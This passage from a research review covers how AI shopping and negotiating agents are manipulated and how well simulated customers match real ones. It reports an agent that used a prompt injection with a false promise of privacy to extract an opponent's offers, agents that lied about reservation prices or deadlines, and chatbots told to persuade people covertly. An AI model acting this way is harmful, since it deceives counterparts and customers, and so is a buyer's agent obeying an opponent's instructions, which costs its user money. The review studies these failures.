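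The researchers then added false claims to some businesses' descriptions. To appeal to authority, a restaurant claimed a Michelin listing and a James Beard nomination. To create social proof, it claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted an invented review. To provoke fear, it warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The researchers compared how many payments the businesses received with and without these claims.

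| Customer's agent | Response to the three kinds of claim |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Payments stayed fairly stable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Payments stayed fairly stable |
| GPT-4o | Paid manipulative businesses more |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Paid them more, especially for authority and social proof |
| Qwen3-4B | Paid them more, especially for authority and social proof |
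| Qwen3-14B | Made too few payments to judge |

The stronger models generally resisted, and the setting may have helped them. A customer who wants flautas and outdoor seating gives the agent clear criteria for judging each restaurant, and a Michelin listing is irrelevant to those criteria. The agent would have less information to judge by if the customer had just asked for somewhere good.

Even the models that resisted these claims favored the first proposal they received. When several businesses made proposals, agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model least affected by the false claims, always did so. The agents seem to have accepted the first satisfactory offer without waiting for others. Bansal and colleagues call this anchoring, although the agents weren't letting an early price distort their view of later ones.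 A business dealing with such an agent would gain more by replying quickly than by inventing a deadline.

### Scarcity and urgency on shopping agents

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested shopping agents with labels such as "expert recommended", "best seller" and "limited edition". Studies of this kind usually report how often a label changes the agent's choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that if two labels both change the choice nearly every time, this rate can't show that one is much stronger than the other.

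An agent chooses between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but one has an extra sentence such as "Only a few left in stock." To measure the sentence's effect, the researchers raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%, and estimate the increase at which the agent would choose it half the time. Suppose the agent chooses it 60% of the time when it costs 12% more and 40% of the time when it costs 18% more. The choice would be even at the midpoint, 15%, so the sentence is worth 15% of the price.

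The test used headphones and coffee machines, seven models and 113,472 choices. Agents tend to prefer whichever option comes first, so each product appeared first half the time. At equal prices, agents chose the labelled product at least 95% of the time in six of the tests. Yet the extra price they would accept in those six ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the sentence used to label the product.

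Preferring the labelled product can be rational, since popularity and low stock can be signs of quality. But the agent couldn't check either claim, so a false one would have worked just as well.

Two descriptions of the same return rate give clearer evidence of a bias. One product's description said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's said that 1 in 10 returns it. The positive wording produced one of the largest premiums. At equal prices, however, agents chose the product with that wording less often than the one with the scarcity claim, so a test that recorded only choices would have wrongly ranked the scarcity claim higher.

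Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that gives the probability of each choice instead of writing an answer. Most of the sentences had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims of popularity shifted them. The paper is from October 2026, but many of its seven main models were already old, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

Real shops also use countdown timers, stock warnings and notices about other shoppers. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 web tasks built around manipulative designs, including 80 that use urgency or scarcity and 110 that use social proof. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest suitable bouquet and the site uses a timer to promote a more expensive one, the manipulation succeeds if the agent buys the more expensive bouquet. The table shows how often each type succeeded.

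| Who did the task | Urgency or scarcity | Social proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| o3 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| People | 22.7% | 17.7% |

Each page also had a version without the manipulative design. On those versions, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted result, so the manipulative designs caused the failures. The differences between models are less certain because Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 used different browsing software from the other four models.

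On 100 tasks from real websites, manipulation across all types succeeded against agents 55% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% for people. Only four of the tasks used urgency and six used social proof, too few to give a reliable rate for either.

Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and those that reason more are easier to manipulate. This conflicts with the Microsoft results, where stronger models resisted false claims, and with QwQ's resistance to high opening prices. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the Microsoft market, the agent could question several businesses and compare them with a list of requirements. In *DECEPTICON*, the manipulation was part of the page the agent had to use. The researchers suspect that agents treat prominent messages on a page as instructions. If so, a model that follows instructions better could be easier to mislead. None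 of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, and results for earlier models vary too much to predict how the newer ones would do.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 manipulative designs and read the reasons the agents gave for their actions. The agents often missed the manipulation, but sometimes they recognized it and carried on because they put finishing the task first. They avoided more of the designs when a person watched and stepped in if needed, but supervising took mental effort, and the supervisors tended to focus too narrowly to catch everything.

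## Tournaments and contests between unequal agents

Most of the experiments described so far test a few tactics that researchers chose. In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, most of them at MIT, instead let people from more than 40 countries write the strategies, and set the resulting agents against each other. They published the results in PNAS in 2026. Warm agents closed more deals, but usually on slightly worse terms for themselves. These detailed figures support a narrower claim than the one in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which says that warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

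### An open competition

In the competition, 278 entrants each wrote a prompt with instructions for how a language model should negotiate. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, watching agents bargain turn by turn and revising their prompts. In the first round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table, a case the entrants had not seen. The organizers then told entrants how their agents had done, gave them more practice and invited new prompts. The 197 agents in the final negotiated over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role. There were 115,836 negotiations in the final and 180,098 across both rounds.

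All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their prompts. The organizers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behavior from the entrant's advice. They judged each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the joint value it created in the two contract exercises, the impression it made on its counterpart and the number of messages it needed. To measure the impression, they had the counterpart agent answer Curhan's Subjective Value Inventory.

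In the chair sale, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell their own to the store for $40. A deal therefore created a surplus of $80, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. In the contract exercises, an agent that made no deal got 500 of a possible 3,500 points.

GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being forceful and pressing one's own interests, for instance by setting anchors or pointing to a better alternative. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and agreement between these ratings and GPT-4.5's was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

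The table shows Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates of how much more or less an agent with a warmth score of 100 would earn than an equally dominant agent with a score of 0.

| Exercise | Average over all negotiations | Average over completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +$12 | −$12 |
| Chair | +$6 | −$2 (may be chance) |
| Employment contract | +223 points | −66 points |
| Rental contract | +452 points | −179 points |

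Warm agents did better because they reached a deal more often. In the table sale, the estimates imply that increasing an agent's warmth from 0 to 100 would raise its deal rate from a little over 40% to more than 75%. A completed chair sale was worth $40 to each side on average, so an agent that closed one more negotiation in ten gained an average of $4 per negotiation. An agent would have needed about $6 more from each deal to gain as much by bargaining harder, because agents closed 68% of the chair negotiations.

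The counterparts' satisfaction followed the same pattern. In the chair sale, counterparts rated the warmest agents about 0.5 points higher than the coldest on a seven-point scale, but the difference among completed deals was only 0.02 points. Counterparts seem to have been more satisfied mainly because they got a deal. It is unclear whether people would give similar ratings. In a check on 228 ratings from human negotiators, a model's predictions from the transcripts had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual ratings, which is useful but far from exact.

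Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that dominance helped agents claim value. The effect was clear in the chair sale, where the most dominant agents earned about $6 more per negotiation than the least dominant, and $8 more per completed deal. They also got slightly better terms in completed employment contracts. Dominance brought no clear gain in the other two exercises. It had no clear effect on the deal rate in any exercise, although dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations tended to end without a deal.

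Warmth and dominance scores are poor predictors of how a particular negotiation will go. Together, they explained about 0.2% of the variation in the value claimed in the chair sale.

### Courtesy, questions and tactical empathy

The warmth score combines politeness, useful questions, and the use of sympathy to get a better price, any of which might help a warm agent do well. Two of the warmest prompts, "Mr. Nice Guy" and "Therapist 2.0", both scored 95 for warmth, but they scored 20 and 85 respectively for dominance. The Mr. Nice Guy agent was supposed to be nice whatever happened and to thank its counterpart sincerely in about every second message. The Therapist 2.0 agent was supposed to build rapport and ask why the other side wanted what it wanted, but also to use "every bit of knowledge you gained from active listening" to get more from the deal.

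In one transcript, Mr. Nice Guy sells the chair for $80, which splits the surplus evenly. In another, Therapist 2.0 sells it for $126 and includes a small cushion, although the buyer could have bought a similar chair from the store for $120. Therapist 2.0 sympathizes with the buyer's tight budget and asks about plans for the chair. It also describes $125 as "a bit lower than I can go", when its only alternative was to sell to the store for $40. None of the eight manipulative cues in Akbulut and colleagues' scheme covers this false claim about its reservation price.

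Agents with the warmest prompts expressed thanks about 0.3 more times per message than those with the coldest, and asked about 0.4 more questions. Gratitude and questions were both associated with reaching deals, but they tended to appear together, so the wording of the messages doesn't show which kind of warmth mattered.

Warmth does not seem to have worked mainly as a way to extract money, since the counterparts of warm agents earned more. In the table sale, the counterpart of a fully warm agent earned about $27 more per negotiation than the counterpart of a fully cold one, while the warm agent itself gained only $12. The counterpart also gained more than the warm agent in the other three exercises. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear sign that combining warmth with dominance brought more than the two brought separately. However, these are averages over many prompts and could easily hide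 a few agents like Therapist 2.0 that profited from their sympathy at the other side's expense.

Warmth was not randomly assigned, so even the basic finding might partly reflect other differences between the prompts. One entrant's agent, "Loser", was told only to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, and it made cold agents look worse for reasons that had little to do with coldness. "The Art of the Deal", which scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, was told to lie about deadlines and make personal attacks. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. In one transcript, it insults the buyer's offers and refuses to accept less than $140 for the chair. The buyer leaves to pay $120 at the store, which would have been the sensible choice even if the seller had been polite.

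Researchers could separate the three explanations by using one prompt that fixes the opening price and the concessions, then randomly adding one of three instructions: thank the counterpart, ask about its needs, or ask and then use the answers against it. If thanks alone raised the deal rate, courtesy would be enough. If the third instruction led to higher prices than the second, the gain would come from exploiting what the counterpart had revealed.

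The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied mostly on preparation. Before making offers, it worked through its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities. It came first in points earned and second in counterpart satisfaction, which suggests that an agent can bargain well for itself and still leave the other side content.

Unlike the test in *EvoEmo*, a tournament sets a strategy against many opponents its designer has never seen. It also shows what people choose when they want to win. Among the 157 entrants who took part in both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the first round's feedback, even though warmth was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the shift. A shop that tunes its selling agent by watching rivals could make the same mistake.

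But the entrants were competing for a ranking, and neither side of a negotiation had any money at stake. Agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not build up trust or a bad reputation. The exercises offered gains from agreement, so the competition rewarded closing deals and did little to test whether a warm agent could turn down a bad one. Warm agents may be weak at this, since Luca and colleagues' happy buyers were poor at refusing impossible deals. Their happy sellers closed slightly fewer deals than sellers with no emotion, perhaps because a cheerful tone lacks the attention to the other side's needs that counted as warmth at MIT.

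Walsh reports that Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when treated coldly. The consequences of a rejected offer matter too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and a set of statistical programs played the same multi-player trading games. The statistical programs gained the most, using aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. Rejections evidently did them little harm there, whereas in the MIT competition, a counterpart that walked away ended the negotiation.

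### When one side has a weaker model

The MIT agents all ran on the same model, so the competition can't show what happens when a shop can afford a better model than its customer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with their set of 100 real products. They had DeepSeek-R1, one of their stronger models, play both buyer and seller, and compared the results with those from negotiations in which a weaker model took one of the two roles.

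| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

The last column depends heavily on the expensive properties in the product set, since the average payment was over $1.4 million. For an ordinary purchase such as the $26,995 Toyota Camry, the average discounts would give a price of $25,346 between two strong agents and $26,188 when GPT-3.5 represents the buyer, so the weaker agent would cost its user $842.

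A weak seller would lose much more than a weak buyer. With GPT-3.5 selling, the Camry would go for about $22,311. The car costs the dealer $21,596, so the dealer's profit would fall by about four fifths, from $3,750 to $715. Zhu and colleagues describe weak sellers as earning up to 14% less, but that figure is the fall in sale price, not profit. Buyers probably lost less because they could see the retail price. A buyer who pays that price gives up only the 6% discount a strong agent would have got, while a seller can lose its whole margin.

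Some agents also overspent or sold at a loss. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of negotiations overall, and in almost 18.5% when the buyer had the smallest budget. Stronger models did not always do better. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, in 0.4% of negotiations, while the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did so in almost 3%. Buyers exceeded their budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price, so the users at risk were those with the least to spend.

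When buyers had generous budgets, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though their instructions stated that price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, which gave the seller a figure to use as an anchor. Zhu and colleagues say they had told buyers not to disclose their budget unless strictly necessary, but the prompt they print only forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy". The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't overpay in this way.

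Richer buyers also settled too early. They tended to accept as soon as the price fell within their budget, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap arises because buyers with low budgets need large discounts. A buyer whose budget equals the Camry's wholesale cost, for example, must get at least 20% off to stay within it. Still, the early acceptances suggest that an agent with access to a bank balance may not treat the figure only as a limit.

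Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between models' negotiating scores and their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *AgenticPay*, a benchmark that includes markets with many buyers and sellers, also found substantial gaps between models. But *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to anchor at the extremes of the possible price range, whatever their bargaining position. The findings may be compatible, because a gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is easier to detect than one between four leading models of the same period. Zhu and colleagues' models are all old now, so their results are better evidence that a gap in ability can cost money than of how much it would cost today. Project Deal, an experiment discussed later, used real trades and so is closer to ordinary buying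 and selling.

### Being deceived and being outbargained

A buyer can therefore overpay because the seller manipulates her agent, or because her agent bargains badly against an honest seller. Suppose the student from the laptop example sends an agent to negotiate for her. The shop's minimum is still $400 and her limit is $500. With a capable agent and an honest seller, they settle at $450.

In the first case, she has the same capable agent, but the seller invents another buyer who has offered $470. Her agent believes this, takes $470 as the shop's minimum and settles halfway between that and her limit, at $485. In the second case, she uses a weaker agent and the seller is honest. The seller opens at $560 and asks what she can spend. Her agent answers $500, the seller offers $485, and the agent accepts because that is within her limit.

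The student pays $485 in both cases, $35 more than she needed to, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the shop's records would show that there was no other buyer, and a rule against false claims would remove the cause of the loss. In the second, a fact-checker would find nothing wrong, and an LLM judge would probably find no manipulative cue. She would need a better agent, or one that had no access to her true limit or kept it private.

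Price gaps between models can't show which of these happened. Zhu and colleagues allowed their sellers to lie, so some of the extra 2% that weak buyers paid may have come from deception, which weaker agents might also be worse at spotting.

"Inject+Voss", one of the MIT entries, combined the two. It asked its counterpart to list its first, second and best offers in a set format, and assured it that the answers would not be visible. This is a prompt injection, a message written so that a model will treat it as an instruction. In one negotiation over the chair, the buyer offered $100 and then, in response to the injection, listed $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted the $120, which is what the store charges, so the buyer gained nothing from the deal.

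Inject+Voss came second in the competition for value claimed but ranked in the bottom 12% of agents for counterpart satisfaction. The assurance was a lie, so this was manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition. But the lie worked only because the buyer's agent followed an instruction from its opponent. Walsh notes that a person would probably have recognized the request as inappropriate.

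## Whether simulated customers behave like real ones

The buyer's obedience to Inject+Voss was a real weakness in a contest between agents. But a sales simulation uses a model in place of a human customer, so its results are misleading when the model behaves in ways people would not.

Chen compared simulated customers with people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. The data come from the Chinese matchmaking service described earlier, whose customers are parents. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen cut those 793 off at the payment because later messages about using the service would have revealed the outcome.

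### Comparing the next message

Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them from buyers, and stopped each one after 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages. At each point, Claude received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A labelling model then assigned a stage to both Claude's message and the parent's real one. If the labelling model tends to over-report resistance at some point in a conversation, it should do so for both messages, and the errors should cancel when the two are compared.

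The stages form a scale of engagement: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the simulated customer's score minus the real customer's. Suppose the agent describes a three-month membership. The real mother replies, "I have to start dinner", which counts as resisting, while the simulated mother asks whether the price includes in-person introductions, which counts as considering. The bias at that point is 3 − 0 = +3. If the two customers' messages get the same label at each of the other two points, the conversation's average bias is +1.

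| | Eventual buyers | Eventual non-buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| Resisting, real customers | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Resisting, simulated customers | 13.6% | 13.5% |
| Considering, real customers | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| Considering, simulated customers | 46.6% | 40.1% |

Simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as real ones and considered the purchase almost twice as often. Both reached the point of deciding in 4.3% of messages. The simulator therefore turned many refusals into hesitation, but not into sales. When one real parent replied only "Headache", the simulated parent said they should look into the service. A simulator built on DeepSeek instead of Claude had nearly the same biases, +0.10 for buyers and +0.43 for non-buyers.

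Chen describes the match with buyers as almost exact, but errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Simulated buyers were more interested than real ones by 0.20 and 0.28 at the first two points in the conversation, and less interested by 0.20 at the last, when real buyers were close to paying. For non-buyers, the bias doubled over the conversation, from 0.25 to 0.50.

The comparison also doesn't capture when a parent walked away by simply not replying, because there was no next message to compare, so the real gap may well be larger.

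### Telling the simulator it may lose interest

To reduce the simulator's bias, Chen added an instruction that real parents may be impatient, change the subject or not answer, and that the model should not feign interest out of politeness. The bias for non-buyers fell to +0.10, but the bias for buyers also fell, to −0.19, so the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction made the model act less interested without helping it distinguish which customers should be uninterested.

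That gap is a very demanding test, though, because a parent knows things that the conversation may not reveal, such as whether she can afford the service or has already joined another one. These affect both her next message and whether she eventually pays. Even a simulator that made the best possible use of the conversation would therefore seem keener than people who later left and less keen than people who later paid, which is the pattern the instructed simulator shows.

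Chen's sample also had a much higher share of buyers than the full dataset, where only 28% of customers paid. Weighting buyers and non-buyers by their shares of the full dataset gives an average bias of about +0.31 without the instruction and +0.02 with it. The instruction may therefore have helped more than Chen acknowledges, at least in making the overall level of resistance realistic.

It is less clear that the instruction would produce believable customers over a whole conversation. Chen tested one message at a time, whereas a real customer's reluctance has a cause and tends to persist. Prompts can make a model leave, since Luca and colleagues' angry buyers refused 87% of the time, but it is much harder to make the model leave when a particular person would have left.

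### What an agent would learn

Chen also sorted 595 of the comparisons by what the sales agent had just done, using the simulator without the extra instruction.

| Agent's previous move | Considering, real | Considering, simulated | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitched the service | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Pushed for a decision | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |
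| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 29.8% |
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Suppose a company trains a sales agent by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the customer's next message shows that they are considering the purchase. A pitch would earn the reward 75% of the time with simulated customers, but only 45% of the time with real ones. Pushing for a decision would also seem more effective with simulated customers than it is with real ones, and would meet little more than half as much resistance. The agent would learn to keep pitching and pushing, and would get little practice at noticing when a customer wants to leave. It would then keep pressuring real customers after many of them had lost interest.

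This is a prediction, because Chen didn't train an agent. The table also supports only part of Chen's claim that the simulator's errors are concentrated on pressure tactics. The extra consideration was largest after a pitch and almost absent after a neutral question, but resistance was 8.2 percentage points too low both after a push and after a neutral question. The figures also don't show that pressure drove the parents away, because the agent didn't choose its tactics at random.

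All of this evidence comes from one service, where parents were buying on behalf of their adult children in a culture where people often refuse indirectly. Shoppers elsewhere may behave differently. The labels will also exaggerate the gap between real and simulated parents if the labelling model labels short messages as resistance and real parents write more curtly than Claude does. This error would not average out across conversations, and Chen's second labelling model may share it.

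Checking the labels against human judgment would help only up to a point. In *ConvApparel*, a Google study (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant and then rated how they had felt at each turn. An LLM judge's ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own. People who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.12 for frustration and 0.16 for satisfaction, yet they agreed fairly well with the judge. Both could describe how a customer came across but couldn't tell very well how she felt. A payment record avoids this problem because it shows whether she paid, which doesn't have to be inferred from the conversation.

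### Other comparisons with people

Several larger studies found that simulated users are too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Real users wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were polite in 15% of messages, compared with 49%, and gave the agent less information at once. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct such differences, some of its behavior became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

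Simulations can both overestimate and underestimate how well an agent does with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks based on how often an agent had succeeded with simulated users. The agent succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, and with 31% on tasks it had never completed in simulation. Part of this is probably chance, because each task's simulated rate came from just five attempts, and an agent that fails a task five times will often do better later. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English.

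The participants in these studies were carrying out assigned tasks, so the studies could not show whether a simulator loses interest when a real customer would. Records of real shopping can. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions, 86% of which ended without a purchase. Prompted models correctly predicted the customer's next action at most 11.9% of the time, while a small model trained on real sessions reached 17.3%. Both figures are low, but predicting the exact link someone will click is very hard.

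In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had a model imitate each person. The imitations predicted whether the person would buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but they picked the same product only about 2% of the time. A simulator that always bought would also score 0.9 if about 82% of the people bought, so the score alone doesn't show that the imitations could tell who would leave without buying.

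Simulators do better on questions that depend less on how one person behaves. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that simulated consumers reproduced both the spread of people's survey answers and their ranking of product ideas. This helps in deciding which product to develop, but it is easier to say you would buy something than to pay for it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found simulated users to be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants. However, people using an assistant usually want the conversation to succeed, while a reluctant customer may not. Even for cooperative work the evidence is mixed, since *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found large differences between simulated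 and real users.

Training on human conversations seems to make simulated customers more realistic than better prompts do. Meshi and colleagues trained a simulator on shoppers' conversations with a helpful assistant, then had it talk to a deliberately unhelpful one. The simulator became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did, while a simulator with only a prompt adapted less realistically. Still, a trained classifier could tell simulated conversations from human ones 99% of the time.

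### What persuades a model

Simulated customers may also be persuaded by different arguments than real ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Eight models played the original posters and judged whether each reply would have changed their minds. Their agreement with the real posters was slight, between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person might struggle to guess what would change a stranger's mind too, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the low score. Purely emotional replies succeeded with 41.7% of people but in only 24.3% of the models' judgments, and the models gave too much weight to expertise and personal experience.

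Only about 60 replies were purely emotional, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Chen's matchmaking data suggest that simulations overstate the value of a pitch, but this result suggests that they could understate how much an emotional appeal influences a real person.

Repetition alone can also sway a model. In Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, one persuader only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary simulated listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this than to arguments from GPT-5. The researchers also built a listener that keeps a numerical record of its beliefs and updates them after each argument, and it responded less to repetition than to GPT-5. They assume that repetition wouldn't sway people, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The new listener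 was also barely better than the ordinary ones at predicting individual people's final beliefs.

Models also haggle differently from people. *LLM Rationalis?* compared how the two negotiated the price of a house when the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. With GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the typical price was $225,000, so the seller gave up the entire surplus. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a buyer that offered $350 and then lowered its offer after the seller countered with $375. The simulated seller still made a deal, but a human seller might well have ended the conversation.

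### When two simulators disagree

SalesLLM gives reason to doubt that a simulation can show which selling agent is better. A simulation could do so if its customers differed from real ones in a consistent way, but the selling models' relative scores changed with the customer simulator. Su and colleagues tested the same 15 selling models with customers played by GPT-4o and by their own simulator, CustomerLM. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English. At 0.24, one set accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

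As a selling agent, Doubao-1.5-pro ranked second in English when GPT-4o played the customer and eleventh when CustomerLM did. In Chinese, the same change moved GLM-4-9B from eighth place to first. Most of the English scores fell within a range of less than one point out of ten, so small errors could reorder the models. Even so, a company that used such a ranking to choose a selling agent would be basing its choice partly on which model played the customer.

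Other studies also found that results depend on the simulated user. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. When Moore and colleagues ranked the repetitive persuader against five leading models, it came first or second with the ordinary simulated listeners and last with the new listener.

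Testing agents on several simulators can expose this problem, but agreement between them is weak evidence if they share the same faults. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. *Personality engineering with AI agents* describes a statistical method that uses many model predictions to make estimates from a smaller human sample more precise.

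### Which findings this affects most

The sales rates in SalesLLM, SmartSalesBench and RetailSim are the least likely to carry over to real people, because they depend on a simulated customer's willingness to buy. Rankings of selling agents are also doubtful unless they hold across different simulated customers and at least some real people. Results that favor pressure need particular caution. In RetailSim, for example, sellers earned more when their instructions included a full sales strategy with a reason to buy now, but the simulated buyers may have tolerated pitches that would have made real viewers change the channel.

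The effect of high opening prices is better supported, because decades of experiments with human negotiators have found an effect in the same direction. The simulations are still a poor guide to how many dollars a high opening price would add to what a person pays.

Simulations give better evidence of what selling agents write than of how customers respond. An agent that invents a deadline or gives a false mileage has made that claim whether or not the buyer behaves like a person. How often agents make such claims is less certain, since the DeepMind model used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

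The gap between simulated and real customers matters least when both parties are agents. In the MIT tournament and in Zhu and colleagues' tests of unequal models, the buyer's model was itself under study and did not stand in for a person. If a shopper's agent reveals her budget while haggling with a shop's agent, or obeys that agent's instructions, she will lose real money whether or not her agent behaves as she would.

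## Experiments with human buyers

Many people will still do their own buying, and simulations can't show how much a shop's agent would influence them. Researchers have therefore had people choose products, invest bonus money and haggle with language models.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each person browsed a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive for free. Most did not know that the program had randomly chosen a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

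The researchers promoted the sponsored books in five ways:

- Search: an ordinary search page listed them at the top of each page of results.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed them first, but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing them.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same instructions, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
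- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 in cash. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose between the book and the cash again.

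| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | −1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34.4 points, so about one in three people chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one. The five models had similar effects, but with about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences between them.

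Before the reveal, 30.3% to 38.7% of people kept their book, depending on the condition, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had been talked into a book they didn't want should have preferred the cash. But the test compares the chosen book with a dollar, and the more important comparison is with the book the person would have chosen without the sales pitch. Suppose a reader would have valued her own choice at $4 and values the sponsored book at $2. She would keep either book rather than take the dollar, so the test doesn't detect her $2 loss.

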